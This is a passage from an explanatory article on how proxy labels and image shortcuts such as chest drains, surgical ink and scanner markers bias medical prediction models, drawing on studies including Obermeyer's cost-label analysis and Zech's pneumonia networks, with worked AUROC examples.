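| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. This group accounted for less of total spending than the group selected by predicted cost, but almost the same share of avoidable costs (18.2% against 18.7%). A health system that hoped to save money by preventing emergencies would therefore have lost little by selecting patients on predicted chronic conditions.

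The study's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. Obermeyer and colleagues started with the patients the original product placed above the 97th percentile. They replaced healthier white patients in this group with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known when a prediction is made. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve in practice.

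Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from each band of scores, at the rate doctors enrolled them, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked instead.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because the inputs and the training process stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the disparity. The test only changed scores on existing data,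 so it does not show that patients' health improved.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) found the same effect by comparing two simple linear models that use the original study's inputs and differ only in their label. Training on health instead of cost reduced the racial gap by about 0.47 conditions per patient. The cost model also overestimated the number of conditions by 0.73 more for women than for men, so a man would have had to be sicker than a woman to get the same score. A developer who checked the cost model only for racial bias would have missed this gap between women and men, which the health model did not show.

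### Is cost the right target for a budget?

The fault arguably lies in how the model was used rather than in its prediction. Like the asthma prediction, an insurer's budget forecast has to reflect the care that patients will actually receive, including the effects of any barriers to it. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) accepts that spending forecasts can inform prices and reserves, but argues that they may be the wrong basis for choosing who would benefit from more care.

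That is true, but the product's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, so its developers cannot blame only the hospitals for using it that way.

Avoidable cost is a better target than total cost, even for a care management programme whose only aim is to save money. Care management works mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that total cost was a reasonable choice, because the programmes are partly meant to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most, and they note that most of the industry made the same choice.

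None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, which depends on their health with and without the extra care. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But someone with two badly managed conditions may gain much more from an extra phone call from a nurse than some very sick patients would. Using a health label removes much of the bias in measuring need but leaves this assumption untested.

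### Strokes and frequent users of care

Spending is an obvious proxy for illness, but a diagnosis code is easier to mistake for the disease itself. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) use a model of future strokes to show why the two should not be confused. The model used emergency department patients' demographic data and diagnoses from the previous year to predict a later stroke.

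The strongest predictor was a previous stroke, and a history of cardiovascular disease also ranked near the top. Both make medical sense, but the other leading predictors were accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colonoscopy and sinusitis. People who go to the doctor often are more likely to have these in their records, and also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed when it happens.

As with the Sepsis-3 label, the number of recorded cases depends on how many people have the disease and how many of them doctors diagnose. Suppose a group of 1,000 frequent users of care and a group of 1,000 people who rarely see a doctor each have 20 strokes, many of them mild. Doctors diagnose 18 strokes in the first group and 10 in the second. A model trained on the codes will predict nearly twice the risk for frequent users. If a hospital uses the model to offer preventive care, it will favour people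 who already see doctors often.

Researchers cannot tell from the list of predictors how much of each association comes from use of care. Accidental injuries, for example, may include falls in frail people who really are at higher risk of stroke. Sinusitis and breast lumps are harder to explain this way. To measure the effect of use of care, researchers would need data on undiagnosed strokes, which the record does not contain.

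### Patients without a test result

Doctors can diagnose some diseases only with a particular test. The definitive test for a blocked heart artery is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the arteries and looks for blockages on an X-ray. If nobody orders the test, the patient's record has no result. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which patients have a recorded outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical statisticians have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, in which only selected patients receive the definitive test.

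Developers can count untested patients as healthy, but then the model learns whom doctors chose to test. They can instead leave those patients out, but the tested patients differ from the rest, often in ways the inputs do not show.

Training only on tested patients can badly mislead a model, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model reads only electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors test all 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs and find 200 blockages (20%). Another 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 50 of them have blockages (5%), but doctors test only the 100 whose symptoms are especially worrying and find 40 blockages (40%). A model trained on the tested patients learns that patients with normal ECGs have twice the risk of those with abnormal ECGs, when they actually have a quarter of the risk. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes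 how this error arises when doctors use information that the model does not have.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) faced the problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, when they studied how doctors test for heart attacks. Their data covered 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. After 2.9% of the visits, doctors ordered catheterisation or a stress test, which looks for signs of a blockage while the heart works harder. Of the tested patients, 14.6% later had a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. The researchers trained a model to predict this outcome from information available at the start of the visit.

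Among the tested patients, predictions could be compared directly with results. In the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, only about 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. An estimated 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life gained, so doctors were testing many people who were unlikely to benefit.

The untested patients were harder to judge. Doctors had tested only 38.3% of the highest-risk group, which could mean that they had missed many heart attacks or that they had information the model lacked. If the predictions were right, testing the remaining high-risk patients would find 2,738 cases, about ten times the 266 positive tests in the held-out data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added ECGs for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all the untested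 patients at the highest risk. The original model had overestimated these patients' risk because it was not given the ECG results, which the doctors had seen.

They therefore checked what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days instead of guessing the missing test results. They looked for deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and late diagnoses of a blockage with heart damage. Under widely used clinical rules, doctors should consider a test when the risk of such events exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients but 15.6% in the highest-risk group. That group made up only 0.15% of the untested patients, but the four highest-risk groups together made up 6.9%, and each had a rate above 2%.

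Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients with signs of frailty in their records, because doctors might have recognised the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for surgery or a stent. They also found that many of the remaining high-risk untested patients had not even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give to anyone they suspect of having a heart problem. This suggests that the doctors had not thought of a heart attack.

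More evidence came from comparing hospital shifts, since some teams tested more patients than others and a patient's team depended largely on when they arrived. For patients in general, arriving during a shift with more testing made no significant difference to their health. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing had a one-year death rate that was 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower. This is the most convincing part of the study because it compares similar patients with different chances of being tested. However, teams that test more might also provide better heart care in other ways, which would explain some of the difference.

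The study still relies on proxies. A "positive test" means that the patient received a stent or surgery, so the label partly reflects the cardiologist's decision to treat. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that unnecessary treatment would make tests look more useful than they were, so it could not explain why so many appeared wasteful. Their evidence of missed heart attacks does not use this label. But the study could count later events other than deaths only if patients returned to the same health system.

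### Labels that depend less on access to care

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* calls measurement bias inevitable, and every obvious replacement for cost has some. A count of chronic conditions measures illness better than total spending does, but it includes only diagnosed conditions. Black patients in the 2019 study had fewer outpatient visits a year than white patients (4.31 against 4.94) despite being sicker, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them. The true gap in illness may therefore be larger than the gap in recorded diagnoses.

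Avoidable cost depends less on routine appointments than total cost does. Someone who can't see a family doctor may get sicker and end up in an emergency department, which raises their avoidable cost. Black patients had almost twice as many emergency visits as white patients (0.35 a year against 0.19). Avoidable cost still misses people who stay at home when they are seriously ill, and the same emergency may cost more at one hospital than at another.

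Blood pressure and blood sugar do not depend on a doctor's opinion, but the record contains them only for patients who had them measured. Data on deaths are more complete, because researchers can find deaths in government records even if the patient never returned to the hospital. But a model that predicts death would give little weight to conditions such as arthritis that disable people without killing them. Good treatment can also make a dangerous illness look mild, as it may have done for asthma.

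In their talk slides, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2023) ask which recorded variable should stand for a heart attack, and how researchers would collect the data with an unlimited budget. For a disease with a cheap and safe test, a hospital could test a random sample of people, including those whom no doctor suspects of being ill. It would have to invite people who rarely come in, since a random sample of its current patients would leave them out. If the disease is common enough, a few hundred results could show whether a model trained on ordinary records underestimates the risk for people who seldom receive care. Catheterisation is too invasive to perform on a random sample, so for blocked arteries researchers will still have to rely on later events and on differences in how often doctors test.

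## Treatment marks and hospital marks in medical images

An X-ray shows the patient's body more directly than bills, codes or laboratory orders do, but it can also show that somebody has already acted. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues gave raw images as an example of data that do not depend on a clinician's suspicion. However, an X-ray of a collapsed lung may show the tube that a doctor inserted to treat it, and a photograph of a mole may show ink from a surgeon's pen. Other features, such as the style of the "L" or "R" in the corner of an X-ray, show where or how a technician took the image.

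Treatment marks predict the disease at almost every hospital, but patients who haven't been treated yet don't have them. Hospital marks may stop predicting anything when the model moves to another hospital.

Most of the models in these studies are convolutional neural networks. These networks pass small filters over the pixels to detect edges and textures, combine these into larger patterns over many layers, and output a probability for each diagnosis. Training adjusts the filters, but ordinary training does not restrict the network to the lung or the mole.

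### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain. For cases with a drain, the network had an AUROC of 0.94 and a positive predictive value of 0.90, compared with 0.77 and 0.60 for cases without one.

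The overall AUROC, 0.87, gave no hint of this, because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. If researchers compare both groups of cases with the same images of patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = s · AUROC(drain) + (1 − s) · AUROC(no drain)

Here, s is the share of cases with a drain. With s = 0.8, the formula gives 0.91, slightly above the published 0.87, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues may have used different comparison images for the two groups.

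A patient with a chest drain has already had treatment and is usually out of danger, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Suppose a network detects 95% of pneumothorax cases with a drain and 50% of those without one. It would find 86 of 100 cases in a test set where 80 have drains, but only 50 of 100 in an emergency department, where new arrivals do not have drains yet.

Testing the network at another hospital might not reveal the problem, because doctors there also treat pneumothorax with drains. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn that models relying on common medical practice may generalise well but have little clinical use.

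Label errors may have contributed to the gap between 0.94 and 0.77, so the gap does not prove that the network relied on drains. A computer program had extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from radiologists' reports, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected those labels to be more accurate for images with drains. Wrong labels among the images without drains would lower the AUROC on those images even if the network did not rely on drains.

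*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. Its pneumothorax models were consistently more confident of a pneumothorax when the image contained a drain, and this was true of men and women and of patients with and without the condition. A patient who has a drain but no pneumothorax has no trapped air for the model to detect, so something else must have raised the score. The drain is the obvious candidate, although patients with drains also tend to be sicker in other ways. Researchers could separate the two by editing the drain out of the image and leaving the rest alone. (*RoentMod* describes a program that modifies chest X-rays to find shortcuts.)

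### Hidden subgroups within a diagnosis

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" when a label contains unrecognised subgroups that can affect how well a model performs. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers tumours of different textures in different parts of the lung. They found that models tend to do badly on a subgroup if it is rare, its labels are inaccurate, its signs are subtle, or it lacks a feature, such as a drain, that predicts the label in the other cases.

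Oakden-Rayner and colleagues saw some of these causes in a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". The overall AUROC was 0.91, but it was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked only 60% of the images with that disease as abnormal. Hardware is another sign of treatment, but it is not a shortcut here, because an image that contains it is supposed to count as abnormal. The researchers consider the poor result for joint disease unlikely to matter clinically, since the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

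Gale and colleagues in Adelaide developed a network for detecting hip fractures that had an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures in the test set but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, so it helped least with the fractures that a doctor is most likely to miss. This gap does not suggest a shortcut, because subtle fractures are harder for anyone to see.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that good average accuracy can also hide failures on particular diagnoses in newer models that process both images and text. Hospitals usually compare results across subgroups defined by recorded attributes such as age and sex, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that performance can also depend on properties of the image signal that clinical records do not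 contain.

### Surgical ink beside a mole

Doctors often draw on the skin next to a mole they plan to remove. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether this ink changes the predictions of a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are photographs of the skin taken through a magnifier.

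The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer), before and after drawing beside them with a violet surgical marker. They also cropped the images to remove the ink. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Images | Benign moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Melanomas detected (of 23) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 | 22 | 0.969 |
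| With ink | 58 | 23 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 3 | 23 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the share of benign moles that the network flagged as melanoma from 15.9% to 54.2%. Because the moles were the same in each set, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between patients with and without drains. The paper suggests that ink may have been more common beside the melanomas in the training images. If so, the network learned from doctors' suspicions, as a sepsis model does when it learns from lactate orders. When a doctor marks a harmless mole and then consults the network, the ink may lead the network to flag it, and the doctor may mistake that result for independent confirmation.

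The AUROC fell by only 0.047 because ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, which left much of their ranking unchanged. But the threshold for an alarm stayed the same, so many more benign moles crossed it. The AUROC would probably fall further in a clinic where doctors mark only some moles, because a marked benign mole could then score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

Cropping removed the ink and reduced false alarms to well below the level for images that never had ink. Either something else in the surrounding skin was also causing false alarms, or the network worked better when the mole filled more of the picture. The study included only 23 melanomas, too few to show whether cropping ever hides a sign of cancer.

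### How recognising the hospital raises the AUROC

A model can also score well by recognising where an image comes from. In an invented example, hospital A treats many patients with pneumonia and hospital B treats few. A model cannot see pneumonia at all, but it can tell the two hospitals' images apart, so it gives every patient the pneumonia rate of their hospital:

| Hospital | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without pneumonia | Score for every patient |
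|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| B | 10 | 290 | 3.3% |

Calculating the AUROC involves pairing each of the 50 patients who have pneumonia with each of the 350 who do not, which makes 17,500 pairs. A tie counts as half a correct pair.

| Patient with pneumonia is from | Patient without pneumonia is from | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 40 × 290 = 11,600 | Correct |
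| A | A | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | Tie |
| B | B | 10 × 290 = 2,900 | Tie |
| B | A | 10 × 60 = 600 | Wrong |

The AUROC is (11,600 + 5,300/2) / 17,500, or about 0.81, and the model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals. But every patient at a given hospital gets the same score, so the AUROC within each hospital is 0.5, and the score can't help a doctor there tell which patients are at higher risk.

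In general, if a is the share of patients with pneumonia who come from hospital A, and b is the share of patients without pneumonia who come from there, a model that gives higher scores to hospital A has:

AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

Here a is 40/50 and b is 60/350, which again gives an AUROC of 0.81. The AUROC is 0.5 if a and b are equal. It is 1 if every patient with pneumonia comes from hospital A and every patient without it comes from hospital B.

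### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues found this effect in real X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They then tested the networks on held-out patients from these two sources and on 3,807 images from a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The AUROCs were:

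| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. The pooled test includes many pairs in which a Mount Sinai patient has pneumonia and an NIH patient does not, and a model can rank these pairs correctly by identifying the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

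The network's AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana is more fairly compared with 0.733 and 0.805 than with 0.931, because the Indiana test has no pairs from different hospital systems. By that standard, the network did at least as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data, so the fall from 0.931 does not show that it failed to transfer to a new hospital. It also had a higher AUROC in Indiana than either network trained on a single source, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the difference could be due to chance. The 0.931 would have misled doctors even at Mount Sinai, because they would use the network only on Mount Sinai's own patients.

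Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source of an image. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%). One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the source. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that the clues include subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

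A network that can recognise a hospital does not necessarily use that ability to predict pneumonia. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia made up 5% of every set, but they varied how the cases were divided between the two sources. The third column below uses the formula above to calculate the AUROC of a model that only recognises the hospital:

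| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, NIH and Mount Sinai | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better on the two training hospitals whenever pneumonia was more common at one than the other, regardless of which. This is strong evidence that it used the hospital to make predictions. Its AUROC in Indiana fell as the imbalance grew, which suggests that it learned less about lungs when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap (0.65 to 0.82 for the balanced set and 0.55 to 0.73 for the set in the bottom row).

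### Portable scanners and sicker patients

Zech and colleagues attribute Mount Sinai's high rate of pneumonia partly to how ill its patients were. Most of its X-rays came from portable scanners, which doctors request for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas the Indiana patients were all outpatients. Severe illness makes both pneumonia and a portable scan more likely, so it confounds the relationship between scanner type and diagnosis. A network that recognises portable scans can therefore predict pneumonia from a doctor's earlier decision that the patient was too ill to move.

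The same thing can happen inside one hospital. Among Mount Sinai patients with portable scans, pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. A network told the two groups of images apart in all 6,254 test cases. The emergency department's images had distinctive text and inverted colours, with air in white, but Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand afterwards. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients still has to check for shortcuts that come from how the images were taken.

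Part of the difference between hospitals came from the labels. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than those used for the other two sources. A network that recognised Mount Sinai's images could therefore also learn where the labelling was looser.

### Scanners and hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how much an X-ray reveals about a patient's care. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which about 3% showed a fracture according to the radiologists' reports. They trained separate models to predict 20 facts from the image, and all 20 did better than chance. The AUROC was 0.78 for fracture, 1.00 for which model of scanner was used, 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer,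 and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as showing that the scanner's identity predicts fractures perfectly, but the perfect score of 1.00 was for identifying the scanner from the image. A model that used the scanner and other facts about the hospital process, but no image, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, which was still better than the model that used the image.

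Badgeley and colleagues then tested whether the image model was detecting fractures or the circumstances in which they occur. They kept all 207 images with fractures from the test set and paired each with an image without a fracture. They repeated the test with increasingly similar pairs:

| Pairs matched on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
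| All of these plus scanner, department, order priority and other hospital data | 0.52 |

In the last test, patients with and without fractures were likely to have had similar symptoms and to have passed through similar departments and scanners. The model could no longer distinguish them (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). A developer who had matched patients only on age and sex would have seen almost no drop in performance and might have concluded that the model was sound.

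The design of this model made a shortcut likely. Badgeley and colleagues wanted to compare many models quickly, so they shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels. Shrinking an image can erase a fracture that appears as a thin line, but the type of scanner remains easy to recognise. They then ran the images through a network trained on everyday photographs, without retraining its filters, and summarised its output in ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. The training set also had only 572 images with fractures.

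When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the Adelaide network, its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched pairs. That network had twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed fractures. It first located the hip joint and cropped the image around it, which kept the detail and removed the edges where hospital marks often appear. All its patients came from emergency departments, so their care probably varied less. The researchers also had fewer variables for matching the Adelaide patients, which made the test easier to pass. Still, the result is good evidence that a network can learn to detect fractures if the training images show them clearly.

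Hidden reliance on the care process can also lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice when combining the prediction with what they already know. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a fracture before anyone considers a recent fall, and the fall triples the odds, raising the chance to 25%. Now suppose the model's score also triples the odds, but only because the model has recognised the scanner used for people who have fallen. A doctor who knows about the fall and treats the score as new evidence would arrive at 50% instead of 25%.

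Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake by combining the image model's prediction with the patient data as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. Ranking was only slightly worse, but the predicted risks could still have become too extreme.

### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients, and many took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this nearly the worst case of confounding, because any systematic difference between the collections also separates positive images from negative ones. In the formula for two hospitals, a is 1 and b is 0, so a model that identifies the collection has an AUROC of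 1 even if it detects no sign of the disease.

To reproduce this approach, DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 COVID-19-positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with the 112,120 images of ChestX-ray14, which date from 1992 to 2015 and so could not show COVID-19. The network did very well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

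They also trained a network on the Spanish images, which seemed safer because the positive and negative cases came from the same region and the same research team had published them. But the negative images all came from one hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period. This network also did well on held-out images from its own sources and badly on the American collection and the images from papers.

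DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. It also occurred in simpler models, which are less able to learn complicated patterns. The Spanish positives might also have been harder to classify, because a patient can test positive for the virus and have a normal chest X-ray. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only the images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

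Heat maps of the network's predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the shoulders, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these regions to look for COVID-19. Some reflect how the patient was positioned and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. Patients too ill to stand usually have front-to-back images, so the direction can also reflect triage.

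DeGrave and colleagues tested some of these regions by editing them without changing the lungs, as in the ink experiment. Replacing the left or right marker in a negative image with one from a positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds.

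DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from signs of COVID-19. They argue that half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals and that some of the remaining half probably came from shortcuts that work in both places. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays in images from either source. The conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from such shortcuts. Some of the loss could also have other causes, such as differences in image quality that make real signs of disease harder to recognise.

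In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 network on X-rays from a single institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on held-out patients from the same dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that extended almost a year later. The patients differ from those in the earlier studies, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the modest 0.76 makes the near-perfect scores from mixed collections look even less credible. The fall to 0.67 shows that using a single institution does not guarantee stable performance.

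### Predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict outcomes that no doctor would expect to find in an X-ray, using knee images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. According to Healthcare in Europe, the networks could predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate.

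A knee X-ray does not show what a person drinks, so models that predict beer drinking from one use indirect clues. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the models relied on differences such as X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. This would work if people near one clinic ate or drank differently from people near another. A network could also use sex to predict beer drinking, because men and women have differently shaped knees and may have different drinking habits.

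If the networks had predicted a medical-sounding outcome, such as future knee pain, readers might have mistaken the same accuracy for a discovery. Researchers who report that images predict something new should therefore also show how well the same images predict things they could not plausibly reveal.

Hill and colleagues tried to remove the biases but had little success, because the networks learned to use other patterns. Cropping worked for surgical ink because the ink lies outside the mole, but it is much less likely to work for the effects of a scanner, which cover the whole image. This is also a problem for methods that train a network to use the right part of the body. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise a network during training if its heat map does not resemble an outline of the lungs. They report better focus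 on the lungs and more stable predictions. But most regions of the NIH images were enough to identify their source, so a network that uses only the lungs could still be identifying the hospital.

### Large pretrained image models

Many developers now start with a large model that someone else trained on a huge number of images. The model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and the developers train a small classifier on the embeddings for each disease. If the embeddings contain information about the scanner or the patient's sex, every classifier built on them could use it.

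Cajas and colleagues looked for such information in the embeddings of two American collections of chest X-rays, using seven models on one collection and four on the other. Two of the models, RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, were designed for medical images. They tested whether the embeddings contained information about sex, age and race beyond what the diagnosis could explain:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

Here E is the embedding, A is the attribute (such as sex) and Y is the label. The quantity I measures how much information E contains about A among patients with the same label, and is zero if E contains none.

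They applied 13 detection methods, but three of these gave false positives on artificial data that contained nothing to detect. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in the first collection and two or three in the second. For age and race, the numbers were three or four in the first and two in the second. In each case, at least half of the ten usable methods found nothing. Some disagreement is not surprising, because the methods look for different kinds of pattern. Still, the paper's conclusion that demographic information is detectable across models and hospitals may make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

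Even clearly detecting the information would not show that a classifier uses it. Male and female chests look different, so a good summary of an X-ray may well reveal the patient's sex, but a pneumonia classifier might not use it. Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups. That is a reason to check for the information, although a third factor could cause both the encoding and the gaps.

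Their study also did not look for chest drains, scanner types or hospital markers, so it doesn't show whether classifiers built on these large models still depend on such marks. Researchers could easily repeat the experiments done on older networks by adding ink beside a mole or swapping the markers on two X-rays, then checking whether the new classifier's prediction changes.

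## Predictions that change treatment

The shortcuts in the earlier cases were in the records before anyone used a model, but using a model adds another problem. Doctors who act on its predictions change who gets treatment, which changes patients' outcomes. When a hospital later compares the predictions with those outcomes, a harmful model can look more accurate than before and a useful one less accurate.

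### A harmful model that looks more accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre decides to keep radiotherapy for the patients with the longest expected survival. In its records, which come from a time when everyone received radiotherapy, patients with fast-growing tumours died sooner, so the centre stops giving radiotherapy to such patients. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

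Suppose the centre sees 1,000 patients with each type of tumour. With radiotherapy, 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% of those with slow-growing tumours survive for a year. Without it, 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long.

| Treatment policy | Deaths, fast-growing | Deaths, slow-growing | AUROC of tumour type for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 500 | 300 | 0.60 |
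| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 800 | 300 | 0.75 |

A model that uses only tumour type gives just two different scores, like the model that could only tell two hospitals apart, so its AUROC is also 1/2 + (a − b)/2, where a is the share of patients who died who had fast-growing tumours, and b is the same share among survivors. The AUROC is 1/2 + (500/800 − 500/1,200)/2 = 0.60 before the change and 1/2 + (800/1,100 − 200/900)/2 = 0.75 after it. The model ranks patients better after the change because the new policy caused 300 more deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours, which widened the gap in death rates between the two tumour types.

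Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both, under these assumptions:

- The treatment, the outcome and the one feature in the model each have only two values.
- Doctors previously treated everyone or no one.
- Doctors now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, which splits the two groups.
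- The mix of patients stays the same.

Only one group's treatment then changes. If the AUROC rises, that group's outcomes have moved further from the other group's, and if it falls, they have moved closer. Someone who knows the old policy can therefore work out whether the model did harm:

| Who gets treatment with the model | Who got it before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
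| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

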